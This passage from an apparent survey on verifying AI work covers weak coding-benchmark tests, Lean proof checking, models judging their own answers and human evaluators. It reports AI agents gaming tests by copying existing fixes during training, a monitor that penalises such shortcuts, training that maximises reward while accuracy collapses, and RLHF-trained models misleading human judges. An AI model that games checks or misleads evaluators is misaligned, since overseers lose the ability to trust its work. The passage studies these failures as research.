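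The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the program had to convert a database password to text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

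Researchers find more bad patches when they look harder. An earlier set of additional tests had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote tests aimed at each patch and rejected 26.8% of those that had passed. A test counted if the developers' patch passed it and the agent's patch failed it.

But a patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be acceptable. Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the original patch, and they revised or removed those tests before reporting their main results. They call this a false rejection rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 10.6% is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

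Repeated sampling makes weak tests a bigger problem. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a finding that 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have at least one incorrect patch that passes the tests. Such a patch may be unlikely in a single attempt but may well appear in hundreds. Some of the coverage that Brown and colleagues measured with 250 attempts on a related set of tasks could therefore come from incorrect patches.

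#### What maintainers would accept

Tests also leave out things that a project's maintainers care about. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches.

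Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The rejection rate therefore measures how useful the patches were rather than how often the tests passed incorrect code. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer normally would, and newer models may do better.

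#### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

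One test required a function named get_annotation, although the task description never mentioned that name. Almost any correct patch would use a different name, so drawing more samples would barely help. But a model that remembered the original patch could pass, which means selection with tests like these can favor memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description left out.

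OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests require details that the prompt does not specify, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged incomplete testing to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher did so in 4.1%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark that revises 102 of the 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

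These faults need opposite fixes. Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but each new test may also require something the task did not ask for.

### Training on test results

Developers also use test results to train coding agents, which rewards any method that makes the tests pass, even finding an existing solution such as the project's original fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports a set of training runs in which the agent's patches passed 60.0% of the time. In the 4.3% of runs where the agent found an existing solution, they passed 72.3% of the time.

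The team then added a monitor that examined everything the agent did and reduced its reward for taking such shortcuts. Another AI agent regularly reviewed samples of the first agent's work and looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A "clean" pass is one in which the monitor found no shortcut.

| Benchmark and training | Clean passes | Passes with a shortcut | All passes |
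| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, no monitor | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| Average of three benchmarks, no monitor | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Average of three benchmarks, monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it had far fewer clean passes. Some shortcuts are not false acceptances, since a copy of the developers' fix is usually a correct patch, but such a copy is little evidence that the agent could fix a bug nobody has fixed. The team used the monitor both to train the model and to measure the result, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses.

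The team argues that checking a coding agent's work has become harder than producing it, and that developers must keep improving the verifier as the model improves. The experiment supports the second claim more directly than the first, because a fixed set of tests became less reliable during training. It did not compare the difficulty of checking code with that of writing it.

### When to use an AI patch checker

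An AI model that reads patches can supplement the tests, or replace them when there are none. But as the mathematical analysis showed, filtering a single attempt can only lower the success rate. In Iyengar's example, an AI checker for patches on SWE-bench Verified cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, which means it rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

Rejecting a correct patch matters less if the agent has made other attempts. Iyengar's method for choosing the best settings selected no checker for one attempt, a lenient passing score for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

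A checker can also choose among the agent's possible next steps while the agent is working. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking some steps did not help or led to worse choices. When the checker was used only on steps where the agent was finishing its work, 4% of the total, the agent resolved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost. Checking at regular intervals helped less.

### What a proof checker guarantees

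A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. Lean, the checker mathematicians now use most with AI, does this with a small program called the kernel. The proof covers every case the theorem mentions, so no inputs are left untested.

A verifier that almost never accepts wrong answers makes it possible to find very rare correct ones. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a problem is correct. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, only 2% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it accepts one in a million wrong answers, 99.9% are correct. With a sound proof checker, the user's success rate is therefore close to coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, provided the model writes its proofs in Lean.

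A file that Lean accepts can still be misleading. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which produces only a warning, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Both are easy to detect. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes checks for them on a set of AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. The main files contained no "sorry" and no added axioms, and the release included material for rechecking the proofs with an independent kernel.

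It's harder to tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the Lean statement, but a person has to compare that statement with the original problem. Lean doesn't warn about an error in the statement. For example, if a definition is accidentally so strict that nothing satisfies it, any claim about everything that satisfies it is true but empty. Mathematicians must also judge whether the results matter, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the same ten results.

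The same problem arises when people prove that software is correct. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds up numbers in a loop. A proof that covers only an input of zero is valid, but shows nothing about positive inputs. *SWE-Proof* suggests that formal specifications can still help. A verifier can prove that no input violates a formal specification, whereas tests can only search for one that does. A structured specification in ordinary language did not have this benefit. But someone has to write the formal specification, and SWE-bench tasks come with informal descriptions.

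### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were using Lean on famous open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which included a Lean version. The result implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can even slightly beat the standard approximations unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In November, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) reports that the disproof passed Lean's check.

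The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture the same month. According to the conjecture, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about data cannot, on most random inputs, manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Aaronson had announced an earlier proof, by the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. No proof checker had verified it, and Keller and Klein later retracted it because another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof with an invalid step. The 2026 proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through and understood it.

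For results like these, Lean can check the steps of the proof, but the reader still needs to check the statement and its definitions. A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, for example, must show that for *every* polynomial bound, some polyhedron exceeds it. Lean would also accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem about one particular bound. For the Unique Games Conjecture, the reader must check how the Lean version defines a unique game and NP-hardness.

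A proof about fluids shows why the exact statement matters. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, putting the argument into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. OpenAI says the result establishes statements C and D in the official description of the Navier-Stokes prize problem. Those statements allow an outside force, without which a fluid at rest would stay at rest. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a singularity can form without an outside force, which many people would take to be the question.

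Checking the statement is still much less work than checking a whole proof. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the argument, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it. By contrast, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) describes 1.2 million lines of Lean that a model wrote in three weeks while formalizing a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. A Lean expert found some of the code horrible, but it contained a valid proof of very hard theorems, and nobody needs to read all of it to trust the conclusion.

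Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs divides the work similarly. Software checks submitted solutions automatically, but new problems go through a review before they join the benchmark. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write, and that people need to be able to read it. An AI system can explain a formal statement, but a supervisor who relies on that explanation is again trusting a verifier that can make mistakes.

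## Comparisons of one model as author and as judge

Most questions have no test suite or proof checker, and the cheapest available judge is then often the model that wrote the answers. To find out how useful such a judge is, researchers have a model answer each question many times and grade its own answers. They then use an answer key to measure the verification advantage, the accuracy gained by dropping the answers to which the model gave low grades.

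### Measuring the advantage

Song and colleagues define the advantage for any method of grading. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a question, and let w(y) be a weight that depends on the judge's grade, such as 1 for answers to keep and 0 for the rest. Reweighting produces a new distribution,

π′(y) = π(y)w(y) / Σ π(z)w(z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. The verification advantage is accuracy under π′ minus accuracy under π, averaged over questions.

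Suppose the judge only accepts or rejects. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the judge has true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f, subtracting p from the judge's precision gives the advantage on one question:

advantage = p(1−p)(t−f) / (tp + f(1−p))

This is zero whenever t equals f, as it does for a judge that accepts everything. If the model is right 90% of the time, that useless judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The accuracy of a judge's verdicts is therefore a poor guide to its value.

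The advantage also shrinks as p approaches 1, because few errors remain to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative advantage, which divides the advantage on each question by 1−p. For example, going from 90% to 95% is an advantage of only five points, but it removes half of the errors.

### Which models and tasks benefit

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. On the GSM8K and MATH problems, the smallest models had no advantage with almost any grading method. When the models reasoned first and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative advantage grew steadily with the computing used to pretrain them, but the absolute advantage did not. Every model's most common score for its own work was 10.

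On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the advantage was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it. They also tried small Sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did nothing for the smaller ones, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

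Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend with size has not carried over to reasoning models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that the newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, possibly because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's models, but in 1–2% of those by the older Llama and Qwen models. Counting phrases is a rough measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

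The same models were more useful as judges of other families' answers. Lu and colleagues also found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled the author model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Some of the benefit from judging other families may arise simply because most other models give worse answers than a strong model does, so a strong judge has more errors to remove from their answers than from its own.

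As in the earlier experiments, models gained more from checking on mathematics and logic than on tasks that depend on knowledge.

### How difficulty, author and judge affect the verdict

The advantage combines several things that can change separately. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's solutions to problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. For each problem, each judge saw four right and four wrong solutions from each author model where possible. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

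Judges accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Examples suggest that this is because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares the results. On a hard problem its own answer is likely to be wrong, so it rejects a correct solution that disagrees. This makes repeated sampling less useful, because judges are most likely to reject the correct answers that are hardest to produce.

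The author's strength mainly affected the false acceptance rate. To compare authors fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every author had made at least one error. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak author, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepts 95% of correct solutions from either author, its approval triples the odds that a solution by the weak author is correct, but raises the odds for the strong author by only about 14%.

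In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak authors' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, and the judge could notice the contradictions. A strong author was more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so a judge who read for inconsistencies found none.

Two other reasons are likely. A strong author may already have caught the errors that a quick check would reveal, leaving only those it would miss. And if a problem has a tempting wrong answer, a judge that solves it independently may arrive at the same one. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since they make up a larger share of a strong author's apparent errors.

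On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were steadily better at judging solutions. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) leveled off at about 65% as solving ability rose, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard problems in the other two areas, better solvers were hardly better judges.

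These effects make filtering most useful for authors of modest ability. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points below it after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. With a strong author, GPT-4o improved results little more than a judge with 7 billion parameters did. GPT-4o is weak by current standards, so this doesn't show that a much better judge would fail. But reasoning models used as judges also missed more of the errors made by strong authors than of those made by weaker ones.

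### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) questions the finding that models are no better at recognizing correct answers to factual questions than at generating them. Nobody outside a model's developers knows how often a given fact appeared in its training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one.

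The models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. With more training, recall usually caught up. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly, so the gap between them reopened. The training loss, the error that developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact by replacing the old answer with a new one in the training sentences, the models began to give the new answer. But when asked about each answer, they confirmed both, since the new sentences didn't state that the old one was wrong.

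The researchers could not control the training data of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, so they used public records from 2002 to 2024. Stock-index prices get a lot of coverage, basketball scores less and lottery numbers very little. The models could neither recall nor recognize results that had little coverage. With more coverage they could recognize results but not recall them, and with a lot they could do both. Higher reasoning effort did not close the gap between recognition and recall.

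On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. The recall rate is not directly comparable with the other two, since random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. The model's ability to check a score is still useful, for example when two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model checks each claim separately and its errors are independent, it accepts only the true score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

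Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found no advantage because its models had been trained on the facts often enough for recall to catch up with recognition. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest model in that study missed 59% of the questions. The models may have learned some of the facts well and others not at all, which would also explain the lack of an advantage.

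The two experiments also measure different abilities. Davidson and colleagues showed the model a correct answer and a wrong one that they had chosen. In the earlier study, the model could choose only among answers it had produced, so a model that recognizes the name Hoibalbali but never produces it would have no correct answer to select. The wrong answers it must reject are also its own, so it probably finds them plausible.

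Plausible wrong answers can be harder for models to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a particular song had held a particular place on the Billboard chart in a given week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

### When models answer better than they judge

In some experiments, however, models seem better at writing correct answers than at recognizing them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, testing both how well they wrote a response and how well they picked the correct one from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a document 100% of the time when the wrong options were off topic and 19% of the time when they were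 subtly wrong.

*The Generative AI Paradox* compares models with people, claiming that we would expect a person who writes as well as the model to understand more than it does. This can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. The model's writing and judging scores are also hard to compare, because raters could approve any suitable written response, while the list of options to choose from contained only one correct answer.

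Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the verification advantage more directly by having models choose among their own answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, the chosen answers were not significantly better than randomly picked ones. Choosing lowered Llama-2 7B's accuracy on trivia questions from 37.1% to 20.2%. But the statistical test assumed no advantage by default, so it could easily miss a small one. For example, Llama-3 70B did slightly better on all four of the study's tasks when it chose, though none of these gains was significant.

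*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 905 trivia questions and then had each one judge other models' answers.

| Model | Its own answers that were right | Its verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear to be worse at judging than at answering. Most of the shortfall came from their verdicts on Vicuna-13b, a weak model that often added new questions to its answers. A deeper problem with the comparison is that the accuracy of verdicts depends on how many of the answers are right. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's answers correctly 78% of the time, but approving every answer would have been right about 88% of the time. GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's answers correctly 88% of the time, compared with about 79% for approving everything. GPT-4 could therefore tell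 many right answers from wrong ones, even though its verdicts were on average less accurate than its answers.

The study does show that models don't consistently use what they know when they judge answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly, models gave wrong verdicts 10–20% of the time. GPT-4 also failed to approve about 8% of its own correct answers.

### Training on self-selected answers

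If a model can pick out its better answers, developers can train it on them and repeat the process with the improved model. Song and colleagues showed that one round raises accuracy by at least the verification advantage, minus whatever the new model loses by copying the selected answers imperfectly. When they repeated the process with Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics, the advantage fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for large models as for small ones.

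Single answers became more accurate, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among many samples fell. This was probably because the judge failed to recognize some rare correct answers, so training made them rarer. Some of the improvement also came from formatting rather than better mathematics. The two smaller models gained more in the first round than the advantage could explain, because they had learned to write their answers in the format the grading program expected.

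Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each problem from their model and rewarded it for agreeing with its own majority vote. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems was about the same as when they trained it on the true answers. With the third and largest set, the model reached 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers gave, then began the decline described earlier. With all three sets, its peak accuracy was about double the original model's.

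A model can learn from a vote among its own answers because the most common answer is right more often than a single sample. But rewarding agreement with the vote makes the most common answer more common whether or not it is right. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on two-thirds of the problems. On the other third, it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The table shows what happens if training makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem.

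| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a single sample | 50% | 67% |
| Accuracy of a vote over many samples | 67% | 67% |
| Coverage with many samples | 100% | 67% |

After training, a single sample is as good as the vote, so the verification advantage is gone and further training on the vote can't improve the model. The model also no longer produces correct answers to a third of the problems. Real training can do better than this, because practice on some problems can improve a model's reasoning on others.

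Training still rewards agreement after the vote stops providing useful information. A model can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every problem, as this one eventually did. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy on new problems collapsed, and its outputs suddenly became very different from the original model's.

Three changes helped:

- The researchers could stop training near the peak by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the training problems was enough.
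- They could take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. Training was then stable and worked about as well.
- They could train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. To find these without an answer key, they chose the problems on which the model's samples agreed most.

Fixed answers worked well, which suggests that the original model's votes already contained most of the useful information. Updating the votes during training added little, and it let the model raise its reward by changing the majority answer. Further improvement would need information from another source, such as a better judge, a program that runs code, or some answers known to be correct.

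### What the answer key provides

All of these experiments depend on an answer key for more than the final measurement. Song and colleagues used one to find the passing scores that worked best, Zhou and colleagues used one to give each judge a balance of right and wrong solutions, and Shafayat and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training. A supervisor without an answer key has only the judge's verdicts to rely on.

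A good judge and a bad judge can accept about the same share of answers. Suppose an author is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones. The judge accepts 93% of all answers, and 82% of those are right. Now suppose a better author is right 97.5% of the time, and a better judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. This judge also accepts 93% of all answers, but more than 99% of those are right. A supervisor could not use the acceptance rate to tell the two cases apart.

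Having the model write the missing answer key would not solve the problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models asked to list all the acceptable answers to a question leave some out, even when they can judge individual answers well. Answer keys written by people have gaps too, so a benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong. For creative work, there may be no complete key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that a judge of such work can raise the expected quality of the selected output but cannot guarantee that it is correct.

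If a supervisor instead tests her judge on easier problems with known answers, using a weaker model to write the solutions if necessary, the results will probably overstate how well the judge does on the work she needs it to check. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject more correct answers when problems are harder and accept more wrong ones when a stronger model wrote them.

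## Studies of human evaluators

When there is no test suite, proof checker or answer key, a person usually has to judge the work. People miss errors too, and how many they miss depends on what help they have, what they are checking and how the author learned to write.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model can help a person judge its answers by pointing out what is wrong with them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how much of a model's own judgment reaches a person this way. They fine-tuned single models to do three jobs: summarize one aspect of a text, estimate the probability that a summary has a flaw, and write a critique naming the flaw. They then compared three quantities:

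- G is the average quality of one answer.
- D is the average quality when the model draws n answers and keeps the one it rates least likely to be flawed.
- C is the average quality when the model draws n answers, writes a critique of each, and keeps the one whose critique is least severe according to a person. A critique that the person rejects counts as the least severe of all.

D − G is a form of the verification advantage. If D exceeds C, the model's private ratings separate good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do. Since the same model produces both, it must detect some flaws that it does not describe in a way a person can confirm.

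Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and draws two answers. A perfect selector would be right 84% of the time. If selecting by the model's ratings gives 76% accuracy (D) and a person relying on the critiques reaches 68% (C), she gets only half of the 16-point improvement that the ratings offer. She could trust the ratings instead, but she couldn't check them.

Saunders and colleagues tested models with n = 2 on summaries and several synthetic tasks whose answers and critiques a program could check. D and C were both above G except where a model could not do the task at all. D was above C for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. C was above D for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the difference between D and C stayed about the same as models improved, so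 better models did not explain a larger part of what they detected.

C can exceed D because the person adds information. A model can offer a critique in which it has little confidence, and the person can reject it if it is wrong. D can also exceed C even if the model has no hidden insight into the flaws. The researchers suggest that a model might recognize a careless writer's style and rate the summary low without finding anything wrong with it, but this can't explain the result on the logic puzzle.

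### Critiques as help for evaluators

In the same study, people looked for flaws in summaries, either with eight critiques from the model or without any. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. Evaluators found this flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them, which is still less than half. The writers judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted ones, so the assisted evaluators were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

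McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code rather than summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, which gave them known bugs to test reviewers on. CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to write critiques, caught far more of these bugs than contractors reviewing the code did, even though the contractors could run each program and spent about 50 minutes on it. The researchers had also made the test harder for the AI by asking for bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries.

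CriticGPT also reported more trivial and nonexistent bugs than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited critiques were more thorough than those they wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the contractors' unassisted ones.

Pointing out real bugs to someone choosing among programs lowers her false acceptance rate, but invented bugs may lead her to reject correct programs, which lowers her true acceptance rate. McAleese and colleagues mostly scored the critiques themselves, not decisions to accept or reject programs, so the study does not show which effect is larger.

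"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" came closest to measuring decisions in an experiment that ran CriticGPT on answers a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

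These experiments used models that are now far out of date, and the programs were short. Critiques are also only one proposed way to help evaluators; others include debate.

### Authors trained for approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a reward model predicts people will like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize.

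The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. They trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one that imitated judgments of such arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

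They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had access to the text and three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before RLHF | After | False acceptances before RLHF | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
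| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

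However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the training setup. The code cut the texts so short that the model could not answer about 86–88% of the questions, so it had little chance of learning to be right. The reward models were not given the text at all and could score only how good an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults for the general reward and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They also found that the code had cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

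The study is still useful evidence about human evaluators, who accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to satisfy a judge who could not check the facts. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because a normal setup gives the model and its judge the information they need. The study's faults matter less if a supervisor cannot check the work she is judging, since her feedback then resembles that of the uninformed reward model.

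### Experts checking research proofs

More recent studies ask specialists to check current models' research. In First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, and AI systems try to prove the results. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading and that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. One organizer, Mohammed Abouzaid, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that one reason was that the models made mistakes nobody who understood the terminology would make. A reader who takes fluent technical language as a sign of competence would therefore be misled.

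*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organizers recruited about 30 experts. Two or three experts refereed each of 39 proofs from four AI systems without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was acceptable with at most minor revisions. A user with the same proofs would have needed similar expertise to know which to trust.

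The referees often found that a proof covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. In some proofs, the support for a key claim was an appeal to standard arguments or a citation of a paper that did not contain the result. Spot checks work badly on such proofs because most passages a reader might pick are correct.

Experts also disagreed with one another. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the refereed proofs to test automatic checkers. It leaves out one error-prone system and keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which were 16 of about 30 (13 flawed and three correct). The referees therefore differed in some way on nearly half, though they may sometimes have agreed that a proof was flawed and differed only on how badly. The maintainers in METR's study were similarly inconsistent about human patches.

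One response is to let experts say they can't tell. In *RMA* (2026), at least three mathematicians judged each proof and could mark it inconclusive. For problems from First Proof's first round, a proof counted as correct only if all of them judged it correct. A unanimity rule lowers the false acceptance rate but also rejects more correct proofs.

In the third round, in October 2026, the organizers instead scored a blank page zero and could give a wrong proof a negative score. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, while the other three systems passed four, three and none. A proof could pass with small errors that were easy to correct. Negative scores account for the time that experts spend reading wrong proofs, which the usual measure of coverage leaves out.

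### When the answer key is wrong

The experts who write a benchmark's answer key can make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Each problem had a numerical answer that a model could not easily guess. Five AI agents each made one attempt at every problem.

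With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the key. When the researchers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. No agent solved the remaining problem, which required working out an equation from a picture of its solution.

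Errors of this kind are common in older physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers examined 308 apparent model errors across six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to graders that rejected correct answers, and only 19 to the models themselves.

On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed-matter problems, the experts repaired 29 problems and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on a single try then rose from 61% to 87%. The share of problems it solved at least once in four tries rose from 72% to 98%, so only one problem still seemed to be beyond the model.

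#### Effects on coverage and selection

Errors in an answer key can make a selection problem look like a generation problem, or the reverse. Suppose a model's true coverage is 95% and a selector returns the right answer to 90% of the problems. Suppose also that the key is wrong on 10% of the problems, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, and that the selector never returns the key's wrong answers.

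| Key | Measured coverage | Measured returned-answer accuracy | Measured selection gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 10% wrong, model never gives the key's wrong answer | 85.5% | 81% | 4.5 points |
| 10% wrong, 5% of samples give the key's wrong answer | 95.4% | 81% | 14.4 points |

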